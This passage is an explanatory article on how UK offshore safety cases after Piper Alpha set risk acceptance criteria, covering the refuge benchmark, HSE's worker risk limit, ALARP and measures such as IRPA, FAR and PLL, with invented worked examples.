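# Risk acceptance criteria proposed by operators in offshore safety cases after Piper Alpha

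## Piper Alpha and the safety case regime that followed

A risk acceptance criterion is a stated level against which a company or a regulator judges a calculated risk. For example, a company works out how often a fire is likely to kill people on an oil platform, then compares the figure with its criterion to decide whether the platform is safe enough. In British waters, this comparison is part of a larger document, the safety case, in which the company responsible for an offshore installation argues, with evidence, that it has major-accident risks under control. The company may not operate the installation until the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British safety regulator, has accepted its safety case. Britain introduced this system after the Piper Alpha accident in July 1988.

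### The accident

Piper Alpha was a large North Sea oil and gas platform run by Occidental. Pape, who headed HSE's offshore safety analysis branch, summarised the official account of the night of 6 July 1988 in *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases* (1992). According to that account, the disaster began with a leak of condensate, a liquid made up of light hydrocarbons, probably from a temporary flange that someone had inadvertently exposed to high pressure. The vapour mixed with air and exploded, damaging safety systems and breaking open other equipment. Fires spread across the platform until high-pressure gas pipelines burst and fed them, at first with several hundred kilograms of fuel a second. The heat eventually weakened the supports, and much of the platform fell into the sea. *Process Safety*, an article from the Society of Petroleum Engineers, attributes the scale of the disaster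 mainly to the gas in three pipelines connected to the platform.

The accident killed 167 people. Of these, 165 were among the 226 on board and two were on a rescue vessel, according to FABIG's *Piper Alpha Platform, North Sea, UK, 06 July 1988*, an entry in the industry group's accident records.

Most of the dead were in the accommodation block, and most of them suffocated from smoke and fumes that entered from outside or came off the block's own fabric and fittings as these heated up. STV News' *Piper Alpha* recounts that a section of the wreck containing the galley was raised from the seabed later that year with 87 bodies inside. Pape described uncertainty and confusion in the block, and thought that many of these people might have lived if they could have trusted it to survive for a certain time and if protected escape routes had led out of it.

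The temporary refuge, called the temporary safe refuge in early documents, is a protected place where people gather during an accident and decide whether to leave the installation, fight the fire or wait it out. It only has to last long enough for them to make that decision and act on it, which is why much of the later calculation concerns time.

### What Lord Cullen changed

The government appointed a judge, Lord Cullen, to hold a public inquiry. *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (Barrell, 1992) records that Cullen's report, published on 12 November 1990, made 106 recommendations and that the government accepted all of them at once. Barrell had first-hand knowledge because he ran HSE's new offshore division. About a third of the recommendations dealt with evacuation, escape and rescue, but two proposals changed the whole system.

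Cullen wanted goal-setting rules in place of prescriptive ones. A prescriptive rule specifies the equipment or procedure a company must use, whether or not it suits the platform. A goal-setting rule states what the company must achieve and leaves the engineering to the company. *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* take the second approach to the refuge, for example. The operator of a fixed platform must describe how it will protect people from explosion, fire, heat, smoke and toxic gas for as long as they may need to stay on board after an incident. The description must cover the refuge, the routes to and from it, the means of evacuation, and the facilities inside the refuge for monitoring the incident and organising an escape. This requirement does not specify a fire rating for the walls or a minimum number of doors.

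If nobody tells the company how thick a wall must be, someone still has to decide when it is thick enough. Pape expected operators to develop their own "more detailed specifications or criteria" within the broad goals, which is how companies came to write risk criteria.

Cullen's other proposal was the safety case. British chemical plants already sent safety reports to HSE under rules from 1984, but as Barrell explained, those reports only had to give certain information. Offshore, the company would have to demonstrate that its arrangements were adequate and that it had met certain safety objectives. The regulator would then have to say whether it accepted the demonstration.

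Cullen also wanted a single regulator to take over the work that the Departments of Energy and Transport had shared. At the start of April 1991 that work passed to a new Offshore Safety Division inside HSE. The division started with about 100 staff, had 226 a year later (108 of them inspectors) and was aiming for about 400 by April 1994. The Offshore Safety Act 1992 gave HSE the power to enforce offshore safety law in its own right. It also placed the existing offshore rules under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, the general British statute on workplace safety, so that ministers could replace them one by one with goal-setting regulations.

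### The 1992 Regulations step by step

Ministers made the Safety Case Regulations on 16 November 1992, and most of them came into force on 31 May 1993. Existing installations had a transitional period until 30 November 1995. HSE faced more than 210 cases for these installations alone, according to Hudson's *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators*, an HSE official's progress report from 1994. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) put the industry's compliance costs to the end of 1995 at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion.

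The duty holder, the company legally responsible for the installation, writes the safety case. For a fixed platform, the duty holder is the operator, whom the holder of the oil or gas concession appoints to organise or supervise the work. For a mobile installation, such as a drilling rig that moves from well to well, it is the owner. Consultants may do some of the analysis, and often did, but the company remains legally responsible for the case.

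The case has to cover major accidents, and the 1992 Regulations define these fairly precisely. The term takes in:

- a fire, explosion or release of a dangerous substance that kills or seriously injures someone
- major damage to the structure, or a loss of stability
- a helicopter collision with the installation
- certain failures of diving equipment
- any other event arising from work that kills or seriously injures five or more people

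Pape's example of the last kind was a crane load falling onto a group of workers. He added that the threshold of five does not mean smaller accidents matter less, since companies usually assess and guard against them in a different way.

Much of the safety case is descriptive. It includes scale diagrams and details of the location, the plant for controlling wells, pipelines that could cause a major accident, and the maximum number of people on board. The duty holder must also demonstrate that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, that it has evaluated the risks, and that it has taken or will take measures to reduce the risk to people to the lowest level that is reasonably practicable. Finally, it must show that its management system is adequate to ensure compliance with safety law and that it has arrangements for auditing that system.

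HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, a guidance note for inspectors on the successor regulations, takes "demonstrate" to mean "show" rather than "prove". HSE tells inspectors to use professional judgement rather than extensive scrutiny.

The duty holder then sends the safety case to HSE and waits for acceptance. Under regulation 7, for example, the operator may not decommission a fixed installation unless it has prepared a safety case, sent it to HSE at least six months beforehand, and received HSE's acceptance. After the transitional period ended, anyone who ran an existing installation without an accepted case also committed an offence.

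Under regulation 2(4), HSE accepts a safety case by telling the sender that the "case for health and safety" it puts forward is satisfactory. HSE is judging the argument in the document rather than certifying the platform, and its guidance to inspectors states that acceptance "does not mean that the installation is safe". Although inspectors go offshore before acceptance in some cases and routinely afterwards, HSE bases acceptance on what the company wrote, plus any clarifications and amendments during the assessment, and says that no verification is involved.

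Hudson described a safety case in which the company claimed credit for explosion relief (openings that let the pressure of a blast escape) based on the platform's original drawings. Inspectors found only after the case was accepted that the company had modified the platform and fitted new plant over the years. The case therefore did not describe the platform as it actually was, which put its conclusions about risk in doubt.

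Responsibility therefore stays with the duty holder, partly because HSE is in no position to take it over. Barrell, following Cullen, argued that only the operators can develop effective systems for managing safety on their installations and make them work. He still supported requiring HSE's acceptance, because he thought it would be inconsistent to demand a demonstration and then decline to say whether it had succeeded. He also thought that people who work in an exposed and isolated place were owed an extra level of assurance.

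Once HSE has accepted a safety case, regulation 10 also obliges the duty holder to follow the health and safety procedures and arrangements described in it. A breach is a criminal offence, but there are two defences. The duty holder can prove that following the procedure would not have been in the best interests of people's health and safety and that there was too little time to revise the case. Alternatively, it can prove that someone else's failure to co-operate caused the breach and that it had itself taken all reasonable precautions. On a plain reading, the duty covers what people on the platform do, such as how they isolate a pump before repairing it. It is much less clear that the duty covers a calculated risk figure, which is neither a procedure nor an arrangement.

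The Safety Case Regulations 2005 replaced the 1992 regulations in April 2006, and another set followed in 2015. Both sets kept the duty to prepare a safety case and have it accepted.

### Calculating risk and reducing it

Quantitative risk assessment (QRA) calculates risk from the frequencies and consequences of possible accidents. In an invented example, gas leaks in one part of a platform once every ten years on average, one leak in fifty catches fire, and each fire kills three people on average. Fires then occur 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 times a year, or once every 500 years, and the expected loss of life is 0.002 × 3 = 0.006 deaths a year. A real QRA adds up the risks from many such sequences of events, with better data for some steps than for others.

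Cullen favoured quantitative risk assessment (QRA). After hearing evidence from industry, consultants and regulators, he concluded that it suited offshore platforms because many people live and work on them and the risks are fairly high. Companies were less sure, and some complained to HSE during the 1992 consultation that the draft rules relied too heavily on QRA. Barrell agreed that nobody should use it mechanically or as a substitute for engineering judgement. The final Regulations required "suitable and sufficient" QRA of certain risks, but duty holders were unsure how much that meant, and Hudson reported that some took it to mean none.

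Pape conceded the common objection that risk estimates are very uncertain, but replied that oil companies already bet large sums on estimates at least as uncertain. In sealed bids for drilling concessions, the winner often offers double the next highest bid and perhaps 10 to 100 times the lowest. This shows that rough figures can be useful for making decisions, but not that they are good enough to settle whether a platform's risk falls just above or just below an acceptance limit.

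The other half of the method is the duty to make risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). British courts have established over the years that the duty holder may weigh the risk against the time, trouble, cost and difficulty of avoiding it, and may stop only when these would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The duty holder bears the burden of proof.

If better gas detectors halved the chance of ignition in the example above, they would prevent 0.003 deaths a year, or 0.06 over the platform's remaining 20 years. If they cost £30,000, the company would be paying £500,000 for each death it expects to prevent, and it would struggle to argue that this was grossly disproportionate. Moving the equipment to a separate platform at the end of a bridge would prevent the remaining 0.003 deaths a year. If the move cost £60 million, the company would be paying £1 billion for each death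 prevented, and it could reasonably decline.

An upper limit on risk is a separate test from ALARP. Suppose the company has decided that it will not tolerate such a fire more often than once in 200 years. At one fire in 500 years, the platform meets the limit, but ALARP still requires the company to install the detectors because they are cheap. If an old platform is likely to have such a fire once in 100 years and every remaining improvement is ruinously expensive, the company could keep operating it under ALARP alone, but not under the limit.

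HSE's first benchmark for the refuge was a failure rate below one in 1,000 a year. Pape called ALARP the basic criterion and gave the figure as the level that HSE would generally expect the risk to be below. A company that met the figure still had to reduce the risk further where reasonably practicable.

What ALARP requires also differs between platforms. An improvement that is cheap to include in a new design may be very expensive to add to an existing structure, so a new platform and an old one can have the same calculated risk while only the old one meets the duty. Pape accepted this, writing that ALARP permits significant differences between installations. The 1992 Regulations required every company to demonstrate that it met the duty to reduce risk. HSE expected each company to propose its own criteria for the limit on risk, except for the refuge.

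## Where the first risk figures came from

The exception for the refuge began with Lord Cullen's report. On the day it came out, a minister told the House of Commons that Cullen had made recommendations on the content of safety cases and "on the criteria for acceptance" (Hansard, 1990). HSE later suggested figures for the refuge. It already had a limit on the risk to individual workers, which it had worked out for nuclear power stations.

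### Cullen's acceptance standards

Cullen did not specify in detail where companies should use QRA, except for the refuge. Pape quotes his recommendation that companies should use QRA in each safety case to show "that the acceptance standards have been met" for the refuge, the escape routes, the embarkation points and the lifeboats. Each company should also show that it had taken all reasonably practicable steps to keep people safe in the refuge and on the way out of it.

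The second demand is that a company reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which it can do without a preset figure. But someone must choose an acceptance standard before a company can show that it meets that standard.

Cullen left companies to set their own standards for safety management in general. According to Oil & Gas Journal (1990), he wanted the safety management system to set out the company's objectives, how it would achieve them, the performance standard it had to meet and how it would monitor that standard. For the refuge, however, Pape wrote that "it falls to HSE initially to suggest acceptance criteria" and that companies would be expected to set their own in due course.

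The Health and Safety Commission, the body that oversaw HSE, published the draft Regulations and guidance for comment in February 1992 and received more than 100 responses. Barrell reported that some respondents strongly supported the refuge proposals. Others complained that the concept was too closely tied to large production platforms, the guidance too prescriptive and the acceptance standards too inflexible. Some wanted no minimum standards, so that each company could negotiate its own case with HSE.

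Barrell conceded that Cullen's analysis had mainly concerned large, complex, fixed platforms like Piper Alpha, and that HSE still had to work out how the idea should apply to small installations, mobile ones and those that normally have nobody on board. The duty holder would decide what refuge its installation needed, and HSE would be responsive to a convincing case. But he refused to drop minimum standards. Cullen had argued that they should be tough because they would be one of the main pressures for improvement.

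This is a reasonable argument for having a minimum, especially for old platforms. The company with the worst refuge has the most to gain from negotiating, and if everything is negotiable, it may find negotiating cheaper than rebuilding. The argument does not help much in deciding what the minimum should be, or whether it should be the same for a platform with 200 people on board as for one with 20.

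### The refuge benchmark

According to Pape, the draft guidance tied the figure of one failure in 1,000 years to a stated minimum endurance time, which should be at least one hour. Both figures depend on what "refuge" and "failure" mean.

HSE treated the refuge as a system, so the benchmark covered both the central place where people gather and the routes to and from it. Pape expected that place to be the main accommodation block, or a specially hardened part of it, in most cases.

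The refuge fails if conditions inside it become dangerous to life before people have had enough time to gather, assess the situation, decide what to do and, if necessary, evacuate. HSE judged that these steps would usually take at least an hour. Each company had to show that an hour was enough on its own installation or choose a longer time. If it wanted a shorter time, it would need what Pape called "very stringent justification".

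The routes did not have to last as long as the central place. People use the access routes at the start, before anyone makes decisions, so these routes can fail sooner without trapping anyone. They use the escape routes only briefly, but perhaps late in the incident, when the fire has had time to spread. Pape thought a company could design an escape route for people to pass through rather than stay in, and could assume they would wear smoke hoods.

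Companies also had to count two kinds of failure. The refuge could fail in an accident it was designed to withstand, for example because a ventilation intake did not close when smoke reached it, or the accident could be too big for the design. Cullen's recommendation referred only to "design accidental events", so the draft guidance seems to have gone further than he did. If only the first kind had counted, a company could have designed its refuge for a modest fire and left every larger fire out of the calculation.

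In an invented example, a company declares an endurance of one hour for its refuge. Fires that threaten the refuge occur once in 50 years, and in one of every 40 such fires a ventilation intake sticks open and smoke fills the refuge within 20 minutes. This gives 0.02 × 0.025 = 0.0005 failures a year. Much larger fires, which would break through the walls within the hour, occur once in 2,500 years and add 0.0004. The total is 0.0009 failures a year, just below the benchmark of 0.001.

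If evacuation actually takes two hours, because the platform has many people and few lifeboats, the company must also count fires that would make the refuge uninhabitable in the second hour. If these occur once in 2,000 years, the total rises to 0.0014 a year and the refuge no longer meets the benchmark, although the building is unchanged. A company could therefore improve its figure by underestimating how long people need to evacuate, which is a good reason for HSE to have set a minimum time as well as a frequency.

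The benchmark did not specify how much heat, smoke or blast makes a refuge dangerous to life. Pape said that HSE was considering whether to develop guidance on this with the industry. Two years later, Hudson found that duty holders varied widely in the levels and exposure times they considered hazardous. Two companies could therefore both report one failure in 2,000 years but count rather different conditions as a failure.

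Pape explained the hour by the time people need, but gave no similar reasoning for the 1 in 1,000. He presented the figures as "some initial benchmarks" to help set the scene. The 1 in 1,000 would have been a weak target for a whole industry. If each of the 210 or so existing installations had only just met it, a refuge in British waters would have failed about every five years on average. The figure makes more sense as a level that most installations should beat comfortably once their owners have done everything reasonably practicable.

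HSE did not intend to apply the benchmark mechanically. Pape hoped that companies would make pessimistic assumptions where they were in doubt, and HSE would look for a clear account of those assumptions and of how much the result depended on them. It needed that account to judge a figure against the benchmark. A company could leave out part or all of the refuge if it achieved a similar standard of safety in another way, but HSE would accept this only in special cases where people clearly did not need a refuge.

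A fixed number can still conflict with ALARP. Mansfield noted this in *Proposed Offshore Safety Cases*, which compares them with the rules for onshore chemical plants, but expected companies to find a solution that satisfied both in most cases. Pape's wording could allow an exception for an old platform that misses the figure and has no affordable improvements left, since HSE would expect the risk to be below the figure only "in general".

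### What HSE left to the companies

Pape wrote that, outside the refuge, HSE "does not intend to produce criteria". HSE expected each safety case to contain a policy for using QRA, with the company's own criteria for judging the results. Where appropriate, the policy would also explain how the company weighed costs against benefits to show that its risks were ALARP. For example, a company might state the highest annual risk of death it would tolerate for any worker, and how much it would spend to prevent one expected death.

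The number of criteria a company needed depended on how much it calculated, since it could use an overall risk limit only if it had worked out an overall risk figure. Full QRA combines everything into such figures, but HSE did not ask companies to do this for every hazard and every part of an installation. In some areas the company could calculate only the frequency of an event or the size of a fire, and in others it might do better to rely on established engineering standards.

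Pape's view of what QRA is for helps explain this reluctance to issue figures. He insisted that it should help the operator decide what to do, for example by comparing design options or identifying the equipment on which safety most depends, and that its purpose was "not simply to satisfy some target imposed from outside". He accepted that many companies would hire outsiders to do some of the calculations, but thought it vital that the companies use the results in their own decisions. A company that has had to choose and defend a limit has at least thought about what the number means. But it can choose a limit that its platforms already meet, and then only the separate duty to reduce risk further puts any pressure on it.

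HSE regarded the arrangement as provisional. Pape expected the companies to adopt HSE's refuge criteria. He thought that the first round of safety cases might reveal a consensus on the companies' other criteria, which HSE could then develop into more general ones.

Companies had little time to develop criteria of their own. In *One Company's Experience of Formal Safety Assessment*, Wendes (1992) reports that BP had to assess 28 installations at once, in a short time and during an industry-wide shortage of experts. These assessments were the "forthwith" studies, which Cullen wanted operators to carry out without waiting for the new Regulations. They covered matters such as whether emergency systems would survive an accident and whether people could get off the platform. BP relied mainly on engineering judgement and consequence modelling. Consequence modelling estimates how far a fire or gas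 cloud would reach but not how often one will occur, so much of this early work produced no frequency to compare with a criterion. BP added more sophisticated modelling and risk assessment later, where appropriate.

There was also little published experience to draw on. Jongebloed, Wardenier and Vrouwenvelder (1992) reviewed the literature on offshore safety assessment at Delft University of Technology, and their main difficulty was the lack of substantial information on such a new subject. Operators were therefore likely to give a lot of weight to a figure from the regulator, even if it was only a suggestion.

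By 1994, most duty holders were using QRA well beyond the refuge, even though HSE's guidance emphasised the refuge. Hudson reported that they had found QRA useful for deciding which improvements to make first.

### The limit on risk to one worker

For the risk to an individual worker, companies could start from a figure HSE had published for the nuclear industry. *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*, which HSE issued in 1988 and revised in 1992, gave about 1 in 1,000 a year as the highest tolerable risk of death at work. HSE wrote it because Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station, had recommended that it publish guidelines on tolerable risk.

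HSE divided risks into three bands. It regarded risks in the top band as intolerable in all but exceptional circumstances. People might tolerate risks in the middle band for the sake of the benefits, provided that the risks were ALARP. Risks in the bottom band were low enough to be broadly acceptable. HSE put the boundary between the top and middle bands at 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public.

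HSE based its limit for workers on the risks that people already ran in their jobs. It concluded that a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year was about the most that any substantial group of workers in Britain ordinarily accepted, and took this as the upper limit of tolerable risk. Because the comparison was with jobs in general, HSE could apply the limit to an oil platform as easily as to a reactor.

The weakness of this reasoning is that it infers the risk workers should have to tolerate from the risk they have tolerated in the past. Workers in dangerous jobs may have had few alternatives or not known the risk. The limit also depends on when it is set, because the same method gives a lower limit if the most dangerous jobs become safer.

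The worker limit and the refuge benchmark are both 1 in 1,000 a year, but the first is the chance that a particular worker dies from any accident at work, while the second is the chance that the refuge fails, regardless of who is inside. Mansfield estimated that a typical offshore worker spends 4,000 hours a year on the installation, or about 46 per cent of the year. If a refuge just meets the benchmark and half the people in it die when it fails, the worker's risk from refuge failure is 0.001 × 0.46 × 0.5 = 0.00023 a year, or roughly 1 in 4,300. This is about a quarter of the individual limit. The rest has to cover every other fatal accident at work, such as a helicopter crash or an explosion beside the plant.

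If the same refuge failed once in 500 years, the worker's risk from this cause would double to 0.00046. That would still be less than half the individual limit, even though the refuge would fail twice as often as the benchmark allows. A company that looked only at individual risk could therefore overlook a poor refuge.

Mansfield's figure for onshore workers was 2,000 hours a year at the installation. Offshore workers spend twice as long at theirs, so a limit of 1 in 1,000 a year allows them half as much risk per hour.

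### Whether the law required a number

*The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* only partly support the common description of the British system as one in which operators proposed risk acceptance criteria and the regulator approved them. Mansfield wrote that the proposed regulations specified numerical criteria for the refuge, but Pape placed the figures in the accompanying guidance. The paragraph on the refuge in the 1992 Regulations requires only a description of the arrangements and contains no number.

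The two items after this paragraph in the 1992 Regulations come closer to requiring a criterion. One requires a statement of the performance standards the company has established, and the other requires a demonstration based on the results of its risk assessment. The lists for new designs and mobile installations contain the same two items.

Hudson explained that a performance standard could be qualitative or quantitative, and that it could concern a risk, a particular accident scenario or a single system. For example, "The fire pumps must start within 30 seconds" would be a quantitative performance standard, but it does not set a level of risk that the company will tolerate. Hudson also found that many safety cases did not clearly identify their performance standards, particularly for the systems most important to safety.

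In *Bør Petroleumstilsynet endre sine krav til toleransegrenser for risiko?*, the Norwegian risk analyst Vinnem (2021) compared the two countries and also concluded that the British regulations do not require companies to set tolerance criteria. They rely on ALARP and an upper limit that HSE gives in a supporting document. Norway had required operators to set their own criteria since 1991. Vinnem noted that Britain adopted many Norwegian principles after Piper Alpha, but not this requirement. Britain instead asked for much fuller records of how companies reduced risk, including the measures they had considered and rejected.

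Vinnem described the upper limit as one that a company may not exceed under any circumstances, and gave it as an average individual risk of 1 in 10,000 a year for existing installations and 1 in 1,000 for new ones. He probably transposed the two figures, because they would allow a new platform ten times the risk of an existing one, while new designs usually have to meet a stricter standard under ALARP.

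HSE accepted or rejected each safety case as a whole, so acceptance did not mean it had approved the company's risk criterion. A company could propose a strict limit and still fail because it had missed a hazard or could not connect its analysis to any improvements. HSE could also accept a case before the company had finished reducing the risk. Many operators did not have time to complete the necessary improvements before the transitional period ended, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*. HSE accepted many of their cases on the basis of a continuing improvement programme, which sometimes included improvements to the analysis.

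In practice, a company stated its criteria because HSE expected to find them in the safety case, and HSE judged them as part of the company's argument. Similarly, a company did not break the law merely by exceeding the refuge benchmark, but it would have had to persuade HSE that it could not reasonably do better. Because the benchmark was in guidance, HSE could later change it without asking ministers to make new regulations.

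## Individual-risk criteria and how they are calculated

A company that set its own limit on the risk to workers had to choose how to measure that risk. Three measures are common offshore. Individual risk per annum (IRPA) is the probability that a given worker dies in an accident during a year. The fatal accident rate (FAR) is the expected number of deaths per 100 million hours of exposure. Potential loss of life (PLL) is the expected number of deaths a year among everyone who works on the installation. A platform can meet a limit on one measure and exceed a limit on another, even though all three cover the same accidents.

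### Converting one measure into another

To give a sense of scale, NTNU's *Risk Metrics*, a reference page from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, pictures 100 million hours as 1,000 people working 2,000 hours a year for 50 years. At a FAR of 10, about ten of those 1,000 people would die at work during their careers. The conversions follow from the definitions:

- IRPA = FAR × hours of exposure per year ÷ 100,000,000
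- PLL = number of workers × their average IRPA
- FAR = PLL × 100,000,000 ÷ total hours of exposure of all workers per year

A worker who spends alternate fortnights offshore is aboard for half the year, or 4,380 hours. At FAR 10, this worker's IRPA is 10 × 4,380 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.00044, or about 4.4 in 10,000. A colleague who has four weeks ashore after every two aboard spends 2,920 hours a year aboard and, at the same hourly risk, has an IRPA of about 2.9 in 10,000.

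HSE's upper limit of 1 in 1,000 a year is equivalent to a FAR of about 23 for 4,380 hours of exposure a year and about 34 for 2,920 hours. A company limit of FAR 10 is therefore more than twice as strict as HSE's limit for anyone aboard half the year.

The number of workers used to calculate PLL includes everyone who works on the platform in rotation, not just those aboard at one time. A platform with 100 people aboard needs 200 workers if they alternate fortnights. At FAR 10, each worker's annual risk of death is 0.00044, so the platform's PLL is 200 × 0.00044 = 0.088 deaths a year, or about one every 11 years. Halving the workforce would halve the PLL but leave the risk to each remaining worker unchanged.

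PLL is awkward as a limit because a large platform may exceed it just by being large. It is more useful for weighing costs against benefits. Cox (1990), in *The Application of Risk Assessment to Existing Installations*, argued that this comparison must use the total risk, since the cost is also a total. His simplest index, which is the same as PLL, counts ten deaths in one fire the same as ten separate deaths. Some analysts therefore raise the number of deaths to a power, typically 1.2, so that a fire that kills ten counts as about 16 single deaths. Cox called the choice of 1.2 a matter of policy and "entirely arbitrary".

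He also pointed out that the work of improving an old platform puts people at risk. In an invented example, new fire walls would prevent 0.004 deaths a year on a platform with five years left, or 0.02 in all. If fitting them takes 50,000 hours of offshore work at FAR 20, the work adds 0.01 expected deaths, which cancels half the benefit.

### Which hazards the sum includes

The definition of IRPA leaves open which accidents to count. NTNU defines it for whatever hazards or activities the analyst specifies. The IADC Lexicon entry *IRPA*, which quotes the drilling contractors' 2010 guidelines, defines it only as "the probability that an individual will become a fatality each year".

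A fairly full list comes from Crawley, Grant and Green (1995), in *A Methodology for Concept Risk Assessment of Offshore Developments*. They were consultants who developed a quick way of estimating risk at the early design stage, with support from BP and Shell. Their figure for an individual includes:

- the immediate effects of fires and explosions
- deaths in the refuge, or in the lifeboats after people abandon it
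- structural collapse from fatigue, corrosion, ship collision or earthquake
- helicopter flights to and from shore and between platforms
- ordinary occupational accidents, such as falls and electrocution

They have separate figures for diving, which matters if a design needs a lot of it, and for construction work.

For fires, the analyst multiplies the frequency of ignited leaks by the probability that the worker is nearby and by the probability that the fire kills a nearby worker. Cox said that an analysis typically includes several hundred initiating events, such as leaks and ship collisions, and stressed that the frequency of each must include all the real events it represents. If the analyst models one size of hole in a pipe, for example, its frequency must include the slightly larger and smaller holes that the analyst doesn't model.

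The table shows the calculation for one process operator, using invented figures. The operator is aboard for 4,380 hours a year, or half the year, and is on shift for half of that time. The operator spends 40 per cent of each shift near the process equipment, so the chance of being there when a fire starts is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1.

| Hazard | Calculation | Risk of death per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fire or explosion nearby | 0.002 fires a year × 0.1 chance of being there × 0.5 chance of dying | 1.0 in 10,000 |
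| Refuge failure and evacuation | 0.0005 failures a year × 0.5 chance of being aboard × 0.4 chance of dying | 1.0 in 10,000 |
| Structural collapse | Industry average | 0.3 in 10,000 |
| Helicopter travel | 26 flights a year × 4 deaths per million passenger flights | 1.0 in 10,000 |
| Occupational accidents | Industry average | 1.1 in 10,000 |
| Total | | 4.4 in 10,000 |

The total is equivalent to FAR 10. Without helicopter travel it falls to 3.4 in 10,000, or FAR 7.8, and leaving out occupational accidents as well reduces it to 2.3 in 10,000, or FAR 5.3. All three figures are correct for the same worker, but only the last would meet a limit of FAR 6. Since HSE's limit of 1 in 1,000 covers every kind of fatal accident at work, a company can fairly compare only the total with it.

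### Estimating how many people a fire kills

The chance of dying depends on how much heat, blast or smoke a person can survive. Duty holders differed widely on this in the first safety cases. HSE's *Indicative human vulnerability to the hazardous agents present offshore* has since given suggested values for inspectors and analysts. The selection below gives heat in kilowatts per square metre and carbon monoxide in parts per million.

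| Exposure | Survivable | Deaths begin | About half die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat of 6 kW/m² | 1.5 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Heat of 4 kW/m² | Under 3 minutes | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Blast pressure outdoors | 0.21 bar | 0.25 to 0.35 bar | 0.5 bar |
| Carbon monoxide for 30 minutes | 500 ppm | No figure | 1,900 ppm |

At 6 kW/m², HSE expects deaths to begin at the longest exposure it treats as survivable, so there is no sharp line between survival and death. Small assumptions about people's behaviour can therefore greatly change the estimated number of deaths. If people need a minute and a half to get along a walkway exposed to that heat, the analyst can assume that nearly all of them live, but about half die if a blocked door makes the journey take three minutes.

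For a large or scattered group, analysts can simplify by drawing a line where half the people exposed would die, then counting everyone inside it as dead and everyone outside as alive. This assumes that survivors inside the line roughly balance deaths outside. HSE also wants analysts to consider doses too small to kill, because someone who cannot see through smoke may not reach the lifeboat. It suggests visibility of at least 10 metres on escape routes, or 3 metres if there are working guide lights on the floor.

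A company may use markedly different values if it justifies them. HSE recommends a "cautious best estimate" for each input, because optimistic values understate the risk and pessimistic ones can lead to unreasonable costs. Pessimism also compounds when an analyst multiplies inputs. Doubling the leak frequency, the ignition probability and the chance of death makes the calculated risk from fires eight times as high.

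### Choosing the group, the hours and the target

A platform can meet a limit on average risk even when some of its workers exceed the limit on individual risk. Suppose 100 workers spend equal time aboard, 20 at FAR 30 and 80 at FAR 5. Their average FAR is (20 × 30 + 80 × 5) ÷ 100 = 10, so the platform meets a limit of FAR 10. But at 4,380 hours a year, the 20 workers at FAR 30 each have an IRPA of 1.3 in 1,000, which is above HSE's upper limit.

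The average can also fall without anyone becoming safer. If the company brings in another 100 workers at FAR 5, the average falls to 7.5, but expected deaths rise from 0.044 to 0.066 a year because more people are at risk.

A company can set one limit for the average risk and another for the most exposed group. In *Risk acceptance criteria*, a set of teaching slides from a Norwegian university, Haugen and Rausand recommend that criteria cover both the average and high-risk activities, which are usually short. Their sample criteria include a maximum FAR of 10 and a maximum individual risk of 1 in 1,000 a year. Even an annual limit for each worker can miss a short, dangerous job, because a fortnight aboard at FAR 100 adds only 3.4 in 10,000 to a worker's risk for the year.

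The company must also decide which hours to count. A worker on 12-hour shifts is on duty for 2,190 of the 4,380 hours aboard. If the company divides the same expected deaths by the hours on duty, FAR 10 becomes FAR 20. Counting all hours aboard makes more sense for major accidents, which can also kill people in the accommodation block, as on Piper Alpha, than for falls and crane accidents, which mainly threaten people at work. The company can use either basis, but it must use the same one for the limit and the calculated risk.

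A company may also set a lower limit for new platforms, which Pape expected to include state-of-the-art safety features. Layout in particular is cheaper to get right at the start. Crawley and colleagues put the cost of space at about £2,000 per square metre offshore, compared with £5 on land, and warned designers not to leave the separation of hazards until later, when they would have to pay for it. A company might therefore allow a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year on its existing platforms but design new ones to 1 in 2,000.

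None of these choices is purely technical. *Risk criteria* (2017), an article by the risk consultancy DNV, describes the final values as the organisation's own judgement, which technical advice can guide but not determine. Haugen and Rausand cite a Norwegian standard that requires companies to set their criteria before the analysis. This prevents a company from choosing a limit it already knows it meets, but the company could still adjust the analysis to meet the limit.

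### Why the results are uncertain

The inputs vary in quality. Helicopter and occupational accidents happen often enough for analysts to use statistics, but large platform fires are rare, so their frequency has to be built up from smaller events. Pape thought a company's own maintenance records were the best source of equipment failure rates. If these were too sparse, the company had to use industry averages, which might not fit its platform. Averages may also miss rare but serious breaches of the rules. He suggested working out how often such a breach would have to occur to change the result significantly.

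Analysts had few common methods. According to Cox, nobody had done a full risk analysis of a platform in British waters before Piper Alpha. Spouge (1999), in *A Guide To Quantitative Risk Assessment for Offshore Installations*, still found no standard reference work on how to do one. The British and Norwegian regulations set requirements for risk assessments but did not specify exactly how to do them. Spouge described the work as "to a large extent a do-it-yourself activity".

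A company cannot easily check its calculated individual risk per annum (IRPA) against experience. A platform with 200 workers and an average IRPA of exactly 1 in 1,000 would average two deaths in ten years, but it would have at least a one in seven chance of having none. A decade without deaths is therefore weak evidence that the risk is below the limit.

### Seven teams assess the same plant

A European project tested how much the results of a risk analysis depend on who does it. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, compared the work of seven teams that assessed the same ammonia storage plant between 1998 and 2001. The teams came from organisations that analyse risk professionally, including HSE's major hazards unit and the consultancy Det Norske Veritas. They received the same documents, visited the site once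 and could question the staff. Each team did its own analysis and also assessed the same 11 accident scenarios. Six teams calculated frequencies, while the seventh counted the safety barriers that would have to fail.

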